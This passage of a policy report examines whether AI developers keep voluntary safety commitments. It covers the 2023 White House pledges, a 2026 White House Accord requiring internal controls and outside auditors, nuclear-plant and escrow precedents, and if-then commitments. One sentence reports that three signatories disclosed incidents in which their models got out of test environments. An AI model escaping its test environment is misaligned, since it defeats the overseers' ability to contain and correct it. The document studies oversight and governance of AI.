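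Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept these commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest.

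| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies averaged about 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the others. Membership may have helped, but these companies also have the most staff to write safety documents and the most reason to expect questions.

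Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate them, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%.

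Companies did much worse on security. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, which cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the commitment to report publicly, none of the promises required companies to disclose what they had done, and publishing too much about security would help thieves. Several companies that scored zero on model weights mostly don't develop models. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

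Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before 2023. By Farrell and Rabin's first test, many of these promises were self-committing, because the companies wanted to do these things anyway. None of the eight commitments required a company to give up a product or any profits. Average compliance with even these mild promises was about half, which is a poor sign for a declaration that would cost a developer billions.

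Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they changed because of the commitment.

### The White House Accord

The next such promise followed the break-ins of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its single page of text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

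- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

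The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense, but promised to carry them out regardless.

Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI “Super Intelligence Force”* reports. But breaking them carries no penalty, and no federal agency supervises them, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes. The companies also did not agree on a common auditor or a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

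The Accord doesn't limit what a developer may earn, how fast it may work or which models it may release, which is why Gan expects the race to go on as before. A developer could keep every promise in the Accord and still automate all of its research the following week. The Accord can therefore show only whether companies will carry out a fairly easy promise when the president and the public are watching, not whether a limit on gain holds after investment.

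The signatories have some reason to do so. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three of them had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Customers would also like to hear that someone independent has checked the controls. Many developers already had internal safety teams before they signed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the outside auditor is the part of the accord most likely to make a company do something new.

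Further coordination among the companies could be legally risky. The same law firm reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If the suits succeed, developers that want to slow down together may need a government to tell them to.

At first the Accord had no deadlines, which made it as hard to check as the 2023 commitments. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.

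Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that date to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds, because it reports to the company's own board.

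## What makes a limit hold after the investment

Governments and voters have sometimes refused a project after the money was spent. Nuclear power supplies two of the most expensive examples.

### Two finished plants that never opened

Austria began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972. A People's Party government had decided to build it, and the Social Democrats went ahead after taking office, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The plant was ready by 1978. Meadows (1987) puts the construction cost at 8 billion schillings, about a billion dollars when she wrote. Maintaining the plant and later winding up its operating company brought the total to 14 billion schillings, according to *after the referendum*, a page on the plant's website.

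The Austrian government wanted to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but the People's Party had withdrawn its support. Bayer explains in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky turned to a referendum because he could no longer get a joint vote in parliament and didn't want his government to act alone. The conservation group Naturschutzbund recalls that the government took a clear yes for granted. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters said no, a margin of about 30,000 in 3.2 million votes. The referendum was binding, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Zwentendorf NPP*, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

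Parliament could have repealed the ban. *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, reports that the operators did all they could to bring about a second vote. They gave up only in March 1985. The owners presumably held on to a plant they could not legally use because they thought the law might change. Bayer finds that the dispute went on until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, so the referendum alone did not settle it. Austria's constitution now forbids anyone to operate a nuclear power plant.

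The Long Island Lighting Company announced its Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in 1965 and expected to pay at most $75 million. By the time it gave up the plant, the cost had reached about $6 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, federal rules required the owners of nuclear plants to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. Suffolk County's legislature resolved in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the county, and Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any plan the company sponsored. Neither the county nor the state licensed reactors, and they could stop the plant only because the company still needed their cooperation on an evacuation plan.

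The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission then got round them by deciding in 1987 that it could license a plant even if local governments refused to take part in the planning. In April 1989 it licensed Shoreham for full power, but Cuomo and the company had already announced a plan to close the plant. The company agreed not to run it, Long Islanders paid for most of the plant through electricity bills, and a state agency bought it for one dollar. The refusal delayed the plant for years, but the dispute ended only with a payment. In terms of the two conditions for stopping a developer, the deal raised the alternative value of the reactor, which was worth almost nothing for any other purpose.

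Nobody had announced either limit before construction began. The cases therefore show that someone can stop a finished project, but not that a limit announced in advance can still hold after the investment.

Zwentendorf and Shoreham were also chosen because they never opened, so they show that such a refusal can hold but not how often one does. Meadows wrote in 1987 that Shoreham and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire were both ready to start and hotly contested. The governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation around Seabrook, much as Cuomo had at Shoreham. But New Hampshire wanted the plant, nobody bought it out, and it has run since 1990.

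### A pause without a veto

In deep-sea mining, those who object control nothing the company needs. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor and says it has spent more than half a billion dollars preparing. In 2021, BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung's battery company pledged not to use deep-sea minerals until the risks were better understood. By the summer of 2025, nearly 40 governments had called for a moratorium or pause.

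None of these calls bound the company. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters under a United Nations treaty, had not finished writing its rules. In April 2025 the company applied instead to the United States, which never joined the treaty, for a permit under a 1980 American law. A few days earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to speed up such permits.

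The governments that want a pause cannot block a permit issued by the United States. They may still have some control over the mining ship, because it belongs to Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, and Switzerland has joined the treaty. Customers can also make mining less profitable by refusing to buy the metal. But a company that can choose its regulator can go to the most willing one, and AI developers may have a similar choice between countries.

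### What has to change

In the standard example, a developer that has spent 100 on preparations worth 30 in other uses stops only if it thinks a ban is at least 75% likely to apply. The table shows how much 50 would lower that threshold if applied in the right place.

| Change | Credibility a ban needs before preparing | Credibility it needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 75% |
| The developer forfeits 50 whenever it goes ahead | 15% | 50% |
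| The developer forfeits 50 only if the government applies the ban | 32% | 60% |
| The remaining cost rises by 50 | 15% | 50% |
| The alternative value rises by 50 | 40% | 50% |

A penalty is less effective if it depends on the same reluctant government. Raising the value of the alternative helps only after the developer has prepared. The other approach is to leave the penalty and the value of the alternative unchanged and make the ban itself more credible.

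### Making the threat believable

A government can give the final decision to someone who will want to apply the limit. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government tempted by inflation should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the earlier example, the government would waive a ban that prevented harm worth 20 but destroyed output worth 30. A regulator who counted harm double would apply the ban, but would still let the project go ahead if the harm were only 10. A regulator who ignored output would stop even nearly harmless projects.

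Delegation fails if the regulator can only give advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders who examine AI companies today can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They suggest that companies first publish the names of the people who can halt a project, then sign contracts that let an outsider halt it, with a law to follow later. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to use or test each power to halt a project while independent observers watch, because an untested power is "a claim, not a fact". Even a tested power is weak if the government can dismiss the regulator who holds it.

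With an automatic trigger, nobody has to make the final decision to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall by an amount it set in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. But people can rush to act before the trigger, and whoever wrote the rule can cancel it. China introduced such a rule in January 2016. Trading was halted on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before a halt stopped them, and regulators then suspended the rule.

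A trigger for AI could use computing power, which is easier to measure than danger, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Fines written into law leave the government less to decide, but the developer can still hope to escape detection. In the example, the prepared developer gains 150 by going ahead instead of stopping if nobody enforces the ban. If it sees a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the fine has to exceed 300 to deter it. At 90%, a fine of 167 is enough. Inspections can therefore replace part of a fine, which matters when the company couldn't pay the full amount.

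Who pays the inspector also matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The companies that signed the White House Accord are to hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

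The law against deception can give some force to a voluntary pledge. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order that put it under supervision. Facebook agreed to a large penalty, $5 billion, only in 2019, after the commission found that it had violated the order.

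An AI developer could be in a similar position if it told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but did not. A pledge to pause is harder to enforce this way. A company that meant its pledge and later announced a change of policy has not obviously deceived anyone, and a court might doubt that the pledge influenced customers. Investors might have a better claim under securities law if a company hid the change from them. The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague.

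### Escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable that the owner loses if it breaks a promise. Patell and Guest propose that the United States place money, other assets or computing power in escrow and forfeit them if it uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This is their main example of a reducible cost.

They see three difficulties. First, if the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then. They suggest permanently keeping American AI chips in a country the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the assets could go back some years after the United States reached a certain level of AI, which would give other countries time to catch up or negotiate.

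Second, depositing a sum large enough to matter may be politically impossible, especially if powerful AI makes the country much richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or include things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. Third, a country with overwhelming military power might take its assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the holder and the intended victim at the same time.

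Escrow might suit a company better than a superpower, because a company can't take its deposit back by force and courts can make the holder follow the contract. There is a precedent in mining, where American law requires coal companies to post a bond before they dig, which they get back once they have restored the land. But some states let large companies guarantee the work with only their own finances. When several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, regulators had little to collect.

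The holder must also be willing to enforce the forfeit, and only after a real breach. A holder that gets to keep the deposit has a reason to claim a breach that never happened. If the penalty is destroying working chips, the holder may prefer to forgive the developer, just as the government preferred to waive its ban. Paying the forfeited deposit to a charity that neither side controls would reduce both problems.

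### Controlling what the developer still needs

Suffolk County's power came from a document that cost almost nothing to write but that the company could not replace. An AI developer that has built a data centre may still need new chips, electricity or permits. Whoever controls these can refuse to supply them at any price, or can raise the developer's remaining costs.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that relies on control of AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a measure of the total calculation used to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper threshold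 is strict, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took four times that many operations.

They think countries could verify this because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold would allow more dangerous models every year. Their proposed agreement therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

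Control of this kind also has no effect once a developer has everything it needs. A company that has trained a model can publish the weights without buying another chip. A permit requirement holds a developer back only if the developer waits for the permit. xAI began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis in 2024, arguing that temporary machines needed no permit, and the county did not grant one until July 2025.

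### Paying for restraint and allowing other uses

The Shoreham deal worked by making it less painful for the company to stop. A government can do the same for an AI developer more cheaply if it bans only the contested action and lets the developer use its equipment for everything else. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would let people keep using existing AI applications, while inspectors check whether chips are running old models or training new ones.

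When equipment is easy to reuse, the developer risks less by preparing, and the machines would remain available for the banned research if it later decided to cheat. A public buyout also reduces the risk of preparing, because a developer that expected the government to refund its whole outlay would have a strong reason to build first and negotiate later. Compensation is therefore safer for projects that a company started before anyone announced a limit, as at Shoreham, than as a standing offer.

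### Permission in stages

Shoreham's owner needed a construction permit before building the plant and an operating licence afterwards, so the most disputed question came up when the money was already spent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed this in 1989 by offering a combined licence, which settles most questions, including emergency planning, before construction. Drug companies face a series of smaller decisions, in which they test a new drug on a few dozen people before they get permission to run a far more expensive trial with thousands.

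The same approach would make a limit on AI easier to apply. The earlier project costs the country 25 to prepare, and the government allows it if it decides after all 25 has been spent. If it decides when the developer has spent 5, going ahead means another 20 in preparation and 20 in harm for output worth 30, so it refuses. It would refuse at any point before the developer had spent 15, which is 60% of the preparation cost, so it has to make its final decision before then.

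Early decisions also make the developer easier to stop. In the standard example, if the developer can recover 30% of whatever it has spent, a ban needs about 44% credibility to stop it when it has spent 10 of its 100, and 75% once it has spent all 100.

The main difficulty is that regulators know least at the beginning. Engineers can judge much of a reactor's safety from the drawings, but a developer may not discover that a model can plan a cyberattack until after training it. Some approval would therefore have to come late, when the developer could argue that it had passed every earlier stage. A government could reduce the pressure to approve by requiring tests on smaller models first and stating in each approval what result would lead it to refuse the next.

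### Binding many developers at once

A developer may be willing to accept a limit only if its competitors do too. An assurance contract solves part of this problem by taking effect only when enough others have signed. In the earlier example, each of two large buyers had to be at least 87.5% sure that the other would join before it would refuse to buy from a developer that automated its research. If they use a contract that binds them only once both have signed, a buyer that signs alone is still free to buy. Signing can't leave it worse off, so it no longer needs to trust the other buyer in advance.

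That is enough for the two buyers because neither gains by cheating once the other refuses. Developers in a race may well gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so their contract also needs a penalty larger than that gain.

If the contract requires everyone to sign, a single holdout can block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only once 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. A lower threshold makes a contract easier to start but leaves competitors outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

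The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying those who sign an agreement if too few others join, so that even someone who expects it to fail gains by signing. But a developer that has already invested heavily and expects to win the race would need a very large payment to sign.

### If-then commitments

The if-then commitment is the best-known attempt to settle a limit before keeping it requires any sacrifice. The developer commits that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will delay the model until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

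His main example is a model that could guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this form. People who expected the danger soon and people who thought it would never come could accept the same rule, because the second group expected it to require little more than some testing. But it is hard to tell when the condition is met. The ideal test would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon with it, but nobody can run that test safely. Developers mostly ask the model easier questions instead. If it fails those, it probably can't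 help a novice make a weapon, but if it passes, they still don't know whether it can. Karnofsky therefore wanted the protections to apply early, when tests suggested that a model was getting close to that ability.

When he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind, and 16 companies had promised to publish them. Developers have kept to the testing better than to the promise to stop. OpenAI added in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in 2026. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to write similar frameworks.

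A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law does more to prevent secret breaches than open withdrawals. The penalty is also tiny compared with the potential gains, so the law's force probably comes mainly from publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

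### Promises that can be kept

A threat to enforce a standard is hard to believe when everyone can see that the standard is impossible to meet, as with the security requirements that Anthropic said no company could meet alone. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep two promises that people often make together: to cap the chance of catastrophe each month, and to let no stage of AI development arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

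In Gan's model, a lab divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Without safety research, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab has to halve the danger almost six times to get below it. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even when all the computing power goes to safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, so the lab has up to 30 months.

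If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months and the government would have to break one of its promises. It could keep both only if productivity were at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. The actual requirement is higher, because this figure assumes the lab spends everything on safety, and such a lab would never develop the model.

Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its AI at the original pace. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan does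 not know whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the assumed value | Can the government guarantee both promises? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, if the lab follows the plan |

Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derived the assumed value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and from the assumption that such a regime amounts to a year's pause. The thresholds are fractions of that value, so they rest on an informed guess. They also depend on safety research remaining useful for later models. If it became less useful, a lab would need more of it.

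The model leaves out whether the developer would obey, but the result affects that too. A developer that thinks safety research is unproductive can foresee that the government will have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline. If it expects fear of a rival country to decide which, it will prepare for the ceiling to be waived.

A government could avoid the conflict by making promises about computing power instead of risk. It might require a lab to use at least 25% of its computing power for safety and 70% for customers, as the AI Futures Project has proposed. The lab can meet those shares however productive safety research is, and the delay is predictable, but the level of danger remains uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a similar rule that delays development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab runs dangerous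 models for longer.
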